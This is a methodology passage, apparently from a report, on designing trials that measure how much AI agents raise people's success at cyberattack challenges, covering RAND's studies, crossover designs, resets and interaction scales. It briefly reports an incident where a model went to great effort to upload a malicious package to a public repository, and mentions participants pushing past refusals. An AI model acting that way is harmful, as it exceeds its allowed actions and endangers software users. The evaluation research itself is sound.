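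### How the verdict on RAND's two studies depends on the comparison

RAND's trial and its later re-test used the same challenges but seem to support opposite conclusions. In the trial, from September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues compared people who had AI chatbots with people who had no AI. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three complete attack chains. The chatbots used leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

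The AI made little detectable difference to whether people completed a chain, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it. Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers suggest that early help gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue.

Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Comparing only the people who finished can also mislead, because AI may change who finishes. If it helps slower novices finish, their times raise the AI group's average completion time and hide some of the benefit.

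In the re-test, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour. Sperisen and colleagues ran it with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that fairly advanced users had been unable to complete a year earlier.

The results on the harder challenges support several verdicts, depending on the comparison.

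| Comparison | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Person with 2025 chatbot against person with no AI | Almost nobody succeeded in either group | AI added almost nothing |
| 2026 agent against person with no AI | The agent solved them all; people solved almost none | AI added almost everything |
| 2026 agent against person with 2025 chatbot | The agent solved them all; people solved almost none | Newer AI systems made the difference |
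| 2026 agent against the best downloadable agent | No data | Unknown |
| 2026 agent judged in absolute terms | The agent solved them all | High capability with little supervision |

The trial is the better experiment because it assigned people to groups and changed only their access to AI. But its results apply to chatbots that were soon out of date. The comparison between the new agent and a person with no AI is more relevant for assessing misuse in mid-2026, though it is weaker evidence.

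It is weaker because the model, the interface and the date all changed between the studies. The 2025 models might also have solved the harder challenges if they had been able to run commands themselves, in which case the interface made the difference. Changing only the scaffold greatly improved GPT-5's results in Lin and colleagues' university test. Opus 4.6 might also have failed in a chat window, with a novice copying commands back and forth. Testing the 2025 models in Claude Code or a similar scaffold, and Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, would help separate these explanations.

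Testing at a later date can itself affect the results, because solutions to similar challenges may have appeared online in the meantime and companies change what their models refuse. The operators also changed, from trial participants to researchers who knew the challenges. The researchers' prompts gave no technical help, but the researchers would have recognised a stalled run more easily than a novice.

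Solving every challenge also doesn't show that pA is 100 percent. Showing that would take repeated runs on freshly reset targets. The targets had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues say future evaluations need because tests on passive systems may soon be too easy to be informative.

### When a novice's uplift is roughly pA minus pH

The re-test's main conclusion is about novices, but no novice took part in it. The reasoning is that a novice using an agent that can succeed alone will succeed about as often as the agent does, so the novice's uplift is roughly pA minus pH. That difference equals uplift minus the operator effect, so the estimate is wrong by the size of the operator effect and exact only if that effect is zero. In the running example, pA minus pH is 0.30 but uplift is 0.45 because that operator improves the agent's performance, whereas a novice could easily make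 it worse.

For a novice who is supposed only to press start, the approximation has three conditions: the novice can start the agent, the agent does not refuse, and the novice does not interfere. Let s be the chance of getting the agent started, r the chance that it then agrees to do the work, and d the drop in its success rate caused by interference. Assume that novices who never get the agent working fall back on their own efforts and succeed at the rate pH. Then:

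uplift = s × r × (pA − d − pH)

Suppose pA is 0.90 and pH is 0.05, so the predicted uplift under the simple argument is 85 points. If 80 percent of novices can start the agent, the agent accepts the task from 75 percent of those, and interference reduces the 85 points to 75, then uplift is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 45 points. Together, these failures remove almost half of the predicted effect, though none of them is extreme.

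Starting the agent is probably the easiest condition to meet. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

Refusals are a larger obstacle, though often a temporary one. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times. If the agent-alone runs used to estimate pA counted refusals as failures, multiplying by r would count some refusals twice. If those runs used a model without safeguards, r has to come from another source. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows that removing safeguards is not enough. Its participants used models without safety classifiers and still gained no detectable advantage in the laboratory, where they had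 to do the physical work themselves.

There is least evidence about interference. A novice might stop a run that looks stuck, reject a correct step or send the agent after the wrong machine. The biology study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is suited to measuring this because it also tested the models alone. It catalogued 28 behaviours among people working with the models, including deference and independence. An equivalent intrusion study would have novices attempt RAND's challenges with Claude Code, and would also run Claude Code alone on the same challenges.

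At least one real attacker seems to have met all three conditions. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies while the agents did the hands-on work. The case shows that this can happen, but not how often, since novices who try and fail are rarely reported. This novice also left serious holes in his own work, so an agent may help a novice break into a system much more than it helps him avoid getting caught.

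If the three conditions hold and pH is close to zero, uplift is approximately pA, and one measurement can help assess both misuse and autonomy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses similar reasoning. Its cyber tier covers a model that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously at no more than the cost of human experts. In practice, this means a 50% success rate on challenges that take a median expert eight hours. The draft treats this ability as a sign that the model would significantly lower the barriers to sophisticated attacks, although it notes that developers could define tiers by uplift instead.

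The shortcut fails when novices can already download a capable agent. If the new agent succeeds 90 percent of the time alone and the downloadable one 85 percent, a novice who can use both equally well gains only 5 percentage points from the new one. The new agent's pA is still 90 percent, which is the relevant figure for what it could do with nobody directing it.

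## Assigning people, agents and tasks to conditions

In a between-subject design, each person works in one condition. In a within-subject design, each person works in several, so researchers can compare the same person's results across conditions. RAND's uplift trial, by Aguirre and colleagues, was between-subject.

Letting people choose their own condition is worse than either design. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest on the training platform Hack The Box included agents. If stronger teams are more likely to bring agents, comparing teams with and without them credits the agents with the teams' skill. In another Hack The Box contest, 73 percent of 120 AI-agent teams completed at least one challenge, against 46 percent of 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens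 when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The samples are large, but nobody assigned the teams at random, so the 27-point gap may partly reflect who signed up for which category.

### How much a within-subject design saves

Suppose scores have variance σ² in each condition, and the same person's scores in two conditions have correlation ρ. With two separate groups of n people, the difference between the group averages has variance 2σ²/n. If the same n people work in both conditions, the variance is

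2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

A strong hacker tends to score well in both conditions, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared advantage.

With a correlation of 0.6 between each person's two scores, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.8σ²/n, or 40 percent of the between-subject figure. A within-subject trial with 40 people is then as precise as a between-subject trial with 200, 100 in each group. *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (Lakens, 2016) gives the general formula, which multiplies the between-subject total by (1 − ρ)/2. Even with no correlation, the total would fall from 200 to 100 because each person supplies two scores.

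A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for a score such as the share of ten challenges solved, but less so for a single challenge that people either solve or don't. With the running example's success rates of 0.10 alone and 0.55 with the agent, the correlation can't exceed about 0.30, even if everyone who succeeds alone also succeeds with the agent. In that best case, about 74 people are needed to match the precision of 200.

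A between-subject trial can recover part of the saving by testing people beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to measure skill and AI experience before randomising, balance the groups on both, and adjust the results for the pre-test scores. If those scores correlate at 0.6 with the final scores, the adjustment removes 36 percent of the variance (0.6²) and reduces the required sample from 200 people to about 128.

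### Why a second attempt is not like the first

People who have captured a flag know where it is, so a second attempt at the same challenge mostly tests their memory. Even a failed attempt teaches them which approaches don't work. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) had 12 people do the same physical task three times, once unassisted, once with paper instructions and once with an AI agent. The researchers analysed first and repeated attempts separately to examine the effect of earlier exposure. Separating them is sensible, but the first attempts alone amount to a between-subject trial with about four people per condition.

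Giving people a new challenge each time solves this problem but does not prevent carry-over, the effect of one condition on performance in the next. Someone who has watched an agent work for a day may learn techniques and use them later without it. Drug trials often include a washout period, long enough for the first drug to leave the body. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) points out that this is often impossible in software engineering because participants would have to unlearn what they had been taught.

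Studies outside hacking disagree about whether carry-over from using AI helps or hurts people when they later work without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit persisted in an exercise immediately after the researchers removed the assistant, with modest gains for less-educated participants. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that after 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people gave up more often and did worse without it.

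Practice complicates comparisons between conditions because people improve as they work, and AI help may affect how much they improve. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone before and after a phase in which some could ask an AI for help. Their reward rate rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The evidence that cheap help slowed learning is weak, and all three groups ended up equally accurate, although the cheap-help group took longer per puzzle.

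Waiting a few weeks may not be enough either. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reviews one experiment in which the effect of a personalised AI dialogue, compared with a neutral one, was smaller after two months but still detectable. In another, people who had worked with a biased AI reproduced its bias when they later worked alone. An operator could presumably pick up an agent's blind spots in the same way.

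Suppose a day with the agent raises a person's later solo success rate from 0.10 to 0.20. If half the participants work alone first and half work alone second, the trial will measure pH as 0.15 and uplift as 0.40 instead of the true 0.45. If a day with the agent lowers later solo success to 0.04, the trial will measure uplift as 0.48. Researchers who don't know the direction of carry-over can't tell which way to correct the estimate.

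Some treatments give participants knowledge they can't unlearn, which rules out most orders of conditions in a within-subject design. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) describes the Tularosa study, which tested whether deception slows down attackers. In the study, 139 professional red teamers, people who attack systems in order to test them, each spent a full day on a simulated network. The study crossed the presence of decoy machines with a warning that there might be deception, and assigned each person to one of the four resulting conditions. A participant who had been warned could not later serve in an unwarned condition, and anyone who spent a second day on the same network would already know its layout.

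Much of the study's effort went into keeping participants from influencing one another. Each had an identical private copy of the network, dividers separated the workstations, and a proctor enforced a rule against discussing the task. The researchers had to exclude 16 people, ten of them because one session started late. The remaining 123 were in four groups of 35, 28, 30 and 30.

Filling four groups with professionals is expensive, but two groups would not have shown that the warning's effect on one measure depended on whether decoys were present. That measure counted intrusion alerts from attempts to use a well-known exploit on real machines. Without decoys, the warning made almost no difference (3.87 alerts per person unwarned, 3.82 warned). With decoys, the average was 2.90 unwarned and 0.87 warned.

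### Matching challenges and balancing the order

A within-subject trial needs challenges that are equally hard, and solving one must not reveal the solution to another. Denker, Tinnel and colleagues (2025), in *SaikoCTF*, built pairs of such challenges to test whether misleading cues could exploit hackers' biases. Each participant faced ten time-limited challenges and took part for about 11 hours in total. For each bias, the researchers wrote an A and a B version with similar objectives, and made each version with and without the cue. Two groups of participants went through the cue and no-cue conditions in opposite orders.

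The pairs worked well enough to reveal a large effect for confirmation bias, where the cue multiplied the odds of biased behaviour by about 13. But the versions within a pair were not fully interchangeable, since the choice of challenge also had a significant effect in two of the analyses. If version A had always carried the cue, part of that effect would have looked like an effect of the cue.

Matching challenges by difficulty is harder when one condition includes an agent. Tang and colleagues found that challenges that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for agents, and vice versa. Two challenges with the same human solve rate could therefore favour different conditions. Researchers should pilot each pair of challenges with both people and agents.

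Reversing the order for half the participants, as SaikoCTF did, is called counterbalancing. It deals well with practice and fatigue if these affect both conditions equally. For example, if practice adds 0.04 to whichever condition comes second, each condition's average rises by 0.02 and uplift stays at 0.45. Counterbalancing does not remove carry-over that runs mainly in one direction, as with the person who learns from the agent. Frattini and colleagues recommend modelling carry-over in the analysis, but only about 3 percent of the 67 software engineering experiments they reviewed did so.

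It is often better to have everyone work alone first, because nothing can then carry over from the agent condition to the solo condition. Similarly, *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* notes that carry-over is unlikely in drug trials when the placebo comes first. The reverse order suits studies of what people retain from assisted work. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied retention, so it put the assisted task first and made the second task similar.

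If people work alone first, practice and fatigue affect only the assisted condition. A small extra group that works alone in both sessions can measure their net effect. Suppose this group improves from 0.10 to 0.14, while the main group goes from 0.10 alone to 0.59 with the agent. Subtracting the 0.04 from the apparent gain of 0.49 gives an uplift of 0.45. This assumes that practice adds as much with an agent as without one, which may well be false if the agent does most of the work. Holding the sessions on separate days would reduce fatigue.

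### A layout with three conditions and three challenge sets

A Latin square is a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column. The square below assigns three groups of people and three challenge sets (X, Y and Z) to the human-alone, agent-alone and human-with-agent conditions.

| Group | Set X | Set Y | Set Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human alone | Human with agent | Agent alone |
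| 2 | Agent alone | Human alone | Human with agent |
| 3 | Human with agent | Agent alone | Human alone |

The agent-alone cells need no people, so each person attends two sessions, working alone in the first and directing the agent in the second. Group 1, for example, attempts set X alone and then set Y with the agent. Nobody sees the same challenge twice, and every set appears in every condition.

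To see how the square handles unequal sets, suppose that X is easier than Y by 0.05 in every condition and Z is harder than Y by 0.05. The expected success rates, leaving practice aside, are:

| Group | Human alone | Human with agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 (X) | 0.55 (Y) | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 (Y) | 0.50 (Z) | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 (Z) | 0.60 (X) | 0.55 |

No single group's difference equals the agent's true effect of 0.45, because each group used an easier or harder task set with the agent than without it. The average of the three differences is 0.45. The agent alone would score 0.45 on X, 0.40 on Y and 0.35 on Z, an average of 0.40, so the estimate of the operator effect, 0.15, is also correct. These results depend on random assignment to groups of equal size.

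If all three conditions involve people, such as no AI, a chatbot and an agent, using all six possible orders balances which condition follows which, as the study of physical tasks did. A simple rotation of three orders puts each condition first, second and third once, but the agent might always follow the chatbot and never directly precede it. Any direct carry-over between the two would then run only from the chatbot to the agent.

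### Resetting the agent and the target

An agent can attempt the same challenge 50 times, each time as if it were the first, but a person or a human-agent pair can't, because the person remembers earlier attempts. Researchers can therefore run the agent alone on every challenge in the square, including those that people attempt, and save people's scarce first attempts for the two conditions that involve a person.

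A run starts fresh only if the researchers clear everything the agent could have kept, including its conversation, notes, saved files and any long-term memory in the scaffold, and also restore the target. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made. That progress was on the target, so wiping the second model's memory would not have removed it. A missed reset can distort measures of cost as well as success rates, and it favours whichever condition runs later.

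Restoring a saved copy of the target, or giving every attempt its own copy as Tularosa did, solves this. An automatic check before each attempt that the target is in its starting state would catch failed resets. Neither measure can undo what an agent does outside the test network. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, a model went to considerable effort to upload a malicious package to a public software repository.

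A reset can't remove what a model learned in training, which may include published solutions. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using unreleased challenges written for the contest and running their agents at the same time as the human competition.

The model may change during a study. One researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests. If all the agent-alone runs took place before such a change and all the operator sessions after it, the change would look like part of the operator effect. Researchers can ask the provider for a fixed version and spread the agent-alone runs over the same dates as the operator sessions.

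Copying also allows a comparison that can't be made with people. Researchers can pause an agent midway through an attack, copy its state and the target's, and let one copy continue alone while an operator takes over the other. The average difference in outcomes over many such pairs estimates what the operator adds from that point on. Each pair still needs an operator who is new to the challenge.

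### Choosing the unit of analysis

If 20 people each attempt ten challenges, the trial has 200 results but far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence about people. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 people each played 40 rounds of a game, defending a network against an automated attacker. The study correctly treats the participant as the unit, with 40 participants in each version of the game, rather than treating the 3,200 rounds as independent.

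The unit of analysis can't be smaller than what researchers assign to a condition. If they assign individuals, the unit is the person. When teammates share what they find, giving an agent to one effectively gives it to all, so researchers should assign whole teams and count each team once. For trials in which whole groups switch conditions, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends stating how many groups followed each order of conditions and whether the same people took part in each period.

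If a conclusion is meant to apply to other challenges, the challenges tested are a sample too. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) measured how much agents helped five people reproduce the results of 20 research papers. The benefit was statistically significant, but the study warns against generalising from so few people and papers. Running an agent 1,000 times on one challenge gives a very precise estimate of its success rate on that challenge, but little information about its success rate on others. Fifty runs on each of 20 challenges, the same total, would give much more.

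The estimated operator effect depends on which people and challenges are sampled. Even if a trial compared 20 operators with 10,000 agent-alone runs, its result would still depend on which 20 operators it happened to recruit.

Frattini and colleagues recommend a linear mixed model, which can estimate these sources of variation together. For an intrusion trial, it could take this form:

score = condition + session + person + challenge + chance

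The "session" term accounts for practice and fatigue, "person" for differences in skill, and "challenge" for differences in difficulty. A logistic version suits yes-or-no outcomes. The model should also let the effect of the condition vary between people and between challenges, or the estimate of that effect will seem more precise than it is. Agent-alone runs have no operator, so each needs a label for its model and scaffold instead of a "person" term.

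## Whether the two contributions add or multiply

A logistic model measures effects as odds ratios, whereas the interaction contrast uses differences. The choice between these scales can determine whether an operator and an agent seem to reinforce each other. In the running example, the agent adds 38 percentage points to the script's success rate and 45 to the person's, which suggests that the agent contributes more with an operator. But it multiplies the script's success rate by 20 and the person's by only 5.5, which suggests the opposite.

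### The same success rates on three scales

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains three ways to measure the interaction between two causes of a disease. Each compares the causes' joint effect with the joint effect expected if neither cause changed the other's effect.

On the difference scale, an effect is a difference between success rates. The interaction contrast, pHA − pH − pA + p0, is zero when the two effects simply add up. On the risk-ratio scale, an effect is a success rate divided by p0, and the measure of interaction is

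(pHA / p0) / [(pH / p0) × (pA / p0)]

This equals 1 when the effects multiply exactly. A value above 1 means positive interaction, and a value below 1 means negative interaction. The odds-ratio scale uses the same formula but replaces each success rate p with the odds, p / (1 − p).

| Scale | Human alone | Agent alone | Both | Both, if no interaction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from p0 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | +0.07 |
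| Risk ratio | 5 | 20 | 27.5 | 100 | 0.275 |
| Odds ratio | 5.4 | 32.7 | 59.9 | 177.9 | 0.34 |

The interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale because each scale gives a different expected success rate for the team. The expected rate is 48 percent if the differences add up, 78 percent if the odds ratios multiply, and an impossible 200 percent if the risk ratios multiply. The team's actual rate of 55 percent is above the first figure and below the other two.

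When the human and the agent each do better than the script, the risk-ratio target is always higher than the difference target. Writing RH and RA for the risk ratios of the human alone and the agent alone, the gap is

p0 × (RH − 1) × (RA − 1)

In the example, the gap between the additive prediction (0.48) and the multiplicative prediction (2.00) is 0.02 × 4 × 19 = 1.52. The gap is zero only if the human or the agent does no better than the script. So whenever both have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of these two scales. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) makes the same point about medical trials. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is fairly uninteresting, since it means only that both causes have an effect.

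The additive and multiplicative scales can disagree in the same way in real data. In a study that VanderWeele and Knol use as an example, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95 percent for those exposed only to smoking, 0.67 percent for those exposed only to asbestos and 4.5 percent for those exposed to both. The interaction contrast is about +3 percentage points, but the ratio of risk ratios is 0.78. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives than starting with non-smokers' homes, even though the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among non-smokers.

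Some interactions have the same sign on every scale. If a person does better than the script but lowers the agent's success rate, the interaction is negative on all three scales. If a novice does no better than the script but raises the agent's success rate from 0.40 to 0.55, the interaction is positive on all three.

### When the script almost never succeeds

Some medical studies yield only ratios, because they compare people who have a disease with people who don't and never observe the underlying risk. Epidemiologists can still test for additive interaction in these studies with the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI). Writing RHA for the risk ratio of the human and agent together, the formula is

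RERI = RHA − RH − RA + 1

This is the interaction contrast divided by p0. In the running example it is 27.5 − 5 − 20 + 1 = 3.5, which equals 0.07 / 0.02.

RERI has the same sign as the interaction contrast, but its size depends heavily on p0. A study with an interaction contrast of 0.01 and a p0 of 0.001 would have a RERI of 10, although its interaction is only a seventh as large as the example's. VanderWeele and Knol therefore warn against comparing sizes unless p0 is known. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* (Basten, van Tuijl and colleagues, 2024) adds that RERI is valid only for factors that raise the chance of the outcome, and that averaging RERIs across studies can be misleading.

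In hacking trials p0 is usually close to zero, which makes RERI very unstable. Suppose researchers run the script 100 times and measure the other three rates exactly. Two successes, the expected number, would give a RERI of 3.5, but one would give 6 and three would give 2.7. The script also has a 13 percent chance of never succeeding, in which case RERI would be undefined because it divides by p0. The interaction contrast would stay between 0.05 and 0.08 in all these cases.

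When the baseline condition has no successes, a common fix is to add a fraction of a success and the same fraction of a failure to every condition. Suppose the script, as the baseline, succeeds in none of 100 runs and the other conditions succeed in 10, 40 and 55. Adding half a success and half a failure gives a relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) of 10, while adding a tenth of each gives 50. The result therefore depends mostly on the size of the fraction, which is arbitrary.

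The ratio scales have the same weakness. As p0 approaches zero and the other rates stay the same, every risk ratio grows without limit, while the interaction ratio shrinks towards zero, from 0.275 when p0 is 0.02 to 0.014 when p0 is 0.001. Almost any team would seem to have a severe negative interaction if the script were bad enough. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026), a paper on clinical study design, assumes for its logarithmic scales that all probabilities are some distance from 0 and 1.

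Odds ratios can't replace risk ratios in the RERI formula either, unless success is rare (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023). In the running example, odds ratios would give a RERI of 22.8 instead of 3.5. Hacking experiments measure success rates directly, so researchers can report the interaction contrast and seldom need RERI.

### What the two would achieve separately

A team can do better than either of its members and still do worse than the same two working apart. Suppose the person and the agent attack separate copies of a target, and the attempt counts as a success if either gets in. If p0 is zero and their successes are independent, the chance of success is

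1 − (1 − pH)(1 − pA)

With pH at 0.10 and pA at 0.40, this benchmark of independent action is 0.46. If p0 is above zero, the formula counts the script's successes twice. Dividing (1 − pH)(1 − pA) by 1 − p0 corrects this and lowers the benchmark in the running example to 0.45.

The table compares independent action with two other benchmarks, taking p0 as zero for simplicity.

| Benchmark | Value | What a higher team rate means |
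|---|---|---|
| Better of the two alone | 0.40 | Synergy |
| Independent action | 0.46 | Working together beats working apart |
| Sum of the two | 0.50 | Some successes needed both |

A team that succeeds 43 percent of the time has synergy, but its members would succeed more often working separately. At 48 percent, working together is better, even though the interaction contrast is −0.02. The sum of the two solo success rates is higher than the rate expected from independent action because it counts twice the attempts on which both would have succeeded alone.

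A team success rate above the sum of the two solo rates is also the most informative result. In the running example the solo rates sum to 50 percent, so the person or the agent would succeed alone on at most 50 percent of attempts combined. The team succeeds on 55 percent, so even if their solo successes aren't independent, on at least 5 percent of attempts the team succeeds where neither would have alone.

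A positive interaction contrast is weaker evidence, because it adds p0 back in. VanderWeele and Knol explain that it demonstrates such cases only if neither cause ever prevents the outcome. That assumption is plausible for smoking and lung cancer, but an operator can easily spoil a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

The combined success rate under independent action depends on which tasks each party can solve. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with success rates of 0.20 for the person and 0.80 for the agent, and both always fail on the other half. Their averages are still 0.10 and 0.40, but if they worked separately, at least one would succeed on 42 percent of attempts, not the 46 percent calculated from the averages. If the person could solve only tasks in one half and the agent only tasks in the other, the same averages would give 50 percent.

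The direction of the error is hard to guess because, as Tang and colleagues found, people and agents don't always struggle with the same challenges. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the benchmark for each challenge separately and then averaging.

### Ceilings that look like interference

An agent that nearly always succeeds leaves an operator little to add. If pA is 0.95, adding an operator can raise the success rate by at most 0.05. If that operator improves on the script by 0.08, the interaction contrast can't exceed −0.03, even if the team never fails. The contrast must be negative whenever 1 − pA is smaller than pH − p0.

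Agents already reach this ceiling on many exercises, including the challenges that Sperisen and colleagues re-tested. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the agent CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest hosted by Hack The Box and Palisade Research. The leading AI teams scored about the same, so they differed mainly in speed.

More teams in general are completing every challenge too. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams completed an entire annual contest in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, although the number and mix of challenges changed.

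A negative contrast at the ceiling means that the operator adds less to this agent than to a script on these tasks, but it is not evidence that the operator and the agent work badly together.

Odds ratios can make the interaction almost disappear, but they are unstable when failures are rare. If an operator raises the agent's success rate from 0.95 to 0.99, the odds ratio is 5.2, close to the 5.4 for the person's effect without an agent. In 100 team runs, though, a rate of 0.99 means a single failure. With two failures the odds ratio would be 2.6, and with none it would be infinite. If the agent never fails on its own, how much an operator might add cannot be measured on any scale.

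Using harder tasks is a better solution because it leaves the operator room to improve the result. If pA falls to 0.40, the operator effect can be as large as 0.60. One way to make the tasks harder is to add active defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend.

Tasks can also be too hard, as the harder attack chains in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues were for nearly everyone. If all four conditions always fail, the interaction contrast is zero, no matter how well the operator and agent might work together on an easier task. If only the script and the unaided person always fail, there is no problem, because the contrast then equals the operator effect.

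Researchers can use pilot runs to find tasks that the agent solves some of the time. They should then measure pA with new runs, since some of the pilot failures will have been bad luck.

### Differences for counting attacks, ratios for comparing tasks

Differences are the right scale for estimating how many more attacks will succeed. If an agent is available for only 100 attempts, giving it to people who would otherwise work without it produces 45 more intrusions, and using it in place of the script produces 38 more. The corresponding risk ratios, 5.5 and 20, rank these two uses in the opposite order, so anyone who relied on them to prevent intrusions would prioritize the wrong one.

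The same issue arises in medicine. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007) discusses a study of male British doctors in which smokers' death rate was 14.6 times as high as non-smokers' for lung cancer and only 1.6 times as high for coronary heart disease. But heart disease is so much more common that it accounted for 382 extra deaths per 100,000 smokers a year, compared with 232 from lung cancer. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the STROBE group's view that the consensus favours the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions.

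Ratios and log-odds are more useful for comparing an agent's help across tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent multiplies a person's odds of success by four on every task. It would raise a success rate of 0.05 to 0.17, 0.50 to 0.80, and 0.90 to 0.97, gains of 12, 30 and 7 percentage points. The agent seems most helpful on the middle task when its effect is measured as a difference, but its effect in log-odds is the same on all three.

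In Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, which covers the contest with 120 AI-agent teams, the conclusion depends on whether solve rates are compared by difference or by ratio. The AI-agent teams, which had people overseeing the agents, solved 42.6 percent of the very easy challenges, and human-only teams solved 19.1 percent. On the easy challenges, the figures were 20.1 and 5.9 percent. From the very easy to the easy challenges, the AI teams' lead shrank from 23.5 to 14.2 percentage points, but the ratio of their solve rate to that of the human-only teams rose from 2.2 to 3.4.

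Hack The Box averaged the ratios for individual challenges and concluded that the AI advantage is largest on medium challenges, where AI teams solved them at 3.89 times the human rate. Measured in percentage points, the advantage is probably largest on the very easy challenges. To lead by 23.5 points at that ratio, the AI teams would have needed to solve about 32 percent of the medium challenges, which is a higher share than they solved of the easy ones. The teams chose their own category, so none of these figures reliably isolates what the AI added.

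Ratios are preferable here only if they vary less from task to task than differences do. In medicine they often do. Vandenbroucke and colleagues note that the relative risks for classic causes of heart disease were similar among men in four countries with very different underlying rates. However, they also cite a study of high blood pressure in which a constant difference fitted better. VanderWeele and Knol add that ratios may appear more stable only because tests for variation have different statistical power on different scales. Researchers could check whether ratios are more stable in hacking by estimating the agent's effect separately on easy and hard challenges.

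Odds ratios also don't average sensibly across tasks. If an agent multiplies the odds of success by four on two tasks with success rates of 0.05 and 0.90, the average success rate rises from 0.475 to 0.573, which is an odds ratio of only 1.5. Analysts should therefore estimate odds ratios within tasks, for example with a logistic model that has a term for each task. Differences in success rate do average correctly, here to about 10 percentage points.

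### Reporting both scales and all four rates

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales, with confidence intervals. They also recommend using one common reference group for all the ratios or, better still, giving the actual risk in every cell. In an intrusion study, the confidence intervals for the interaction may be wide, because estimating an interaction usually takes many more runs than estimating a single effect.

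Suppose researchers report only that the agent multiplies the script's success rate by 20 and the person's by 5.5. These ratios use two reference groups instead of a common one, so readers can calculate the multiplicative interaction (5.5 / 20 = 0.275) but cannot tell whether the agent alone does better than the person alone, or whether the interaction contrast is positive. Readers can answer both questions from the four success rates, which researchers also need to divide credit for the interaction between the operator and the agent.

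The two scales sometimes agree, which makes the finding more robust. In Vandenbroucke and colleagues' example of venous thrombosis, the odds ratio is 3.7 for oral contraceptives alone and 6.9 for a genetic mutation alone. The joint odds ratio is 34.7, which exceeds both the 9.6 expected from addition and the roughly 26 expected from multiplication, so the interaction is positive on either scale.

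A study can report results on both the additive and multiplicative scales from a single model. Sjölander (2018), in *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg*, starts with an ordinary logistic model, uses it to predict each subject's probability of the outcome under each condition, and averages the predictions. An intrusion study could do the same for every challenge under all four conditions, then calculate both differences and ratios from the averages. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an evaluation of AI models, reports differences for their practical relevance and odds ratios for significance tests that adjust for the model and benchmark.

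Medical researchers often neglect the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61 percent assessed interaction but only one reported an additive measure. They suspect this is because standard software for logistic models reports the multiplicative result automatically. In *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of randomised trials, 45 of 52 articles used only relative scales to identify which patients benefited more.

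## Dividing credit with Shapley values

In the running example, the operator and the agent together raise the success rate from the script's 0.02 to 0.55, a gain of 0.53. The operator alone would add 0.08, and the agent alone would add 0.38. The remaining 0.07, the interaction contrast, exists only when both take part, so stating credit as percentages requires deciding how to divide it. The best-known rule for dividing credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It credits each participant with the average amount they add across all possible orders of joining.

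### The operator and the agent as players

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, define a cooperative game as a function v that assigns a worth to every set of players, with a worth of zero when nobody plays. For an intrusion, the players are the operator (H) and the agent (A), and the worth of a set S is its success rate minus the script's:

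v(S) = p(S) − p0

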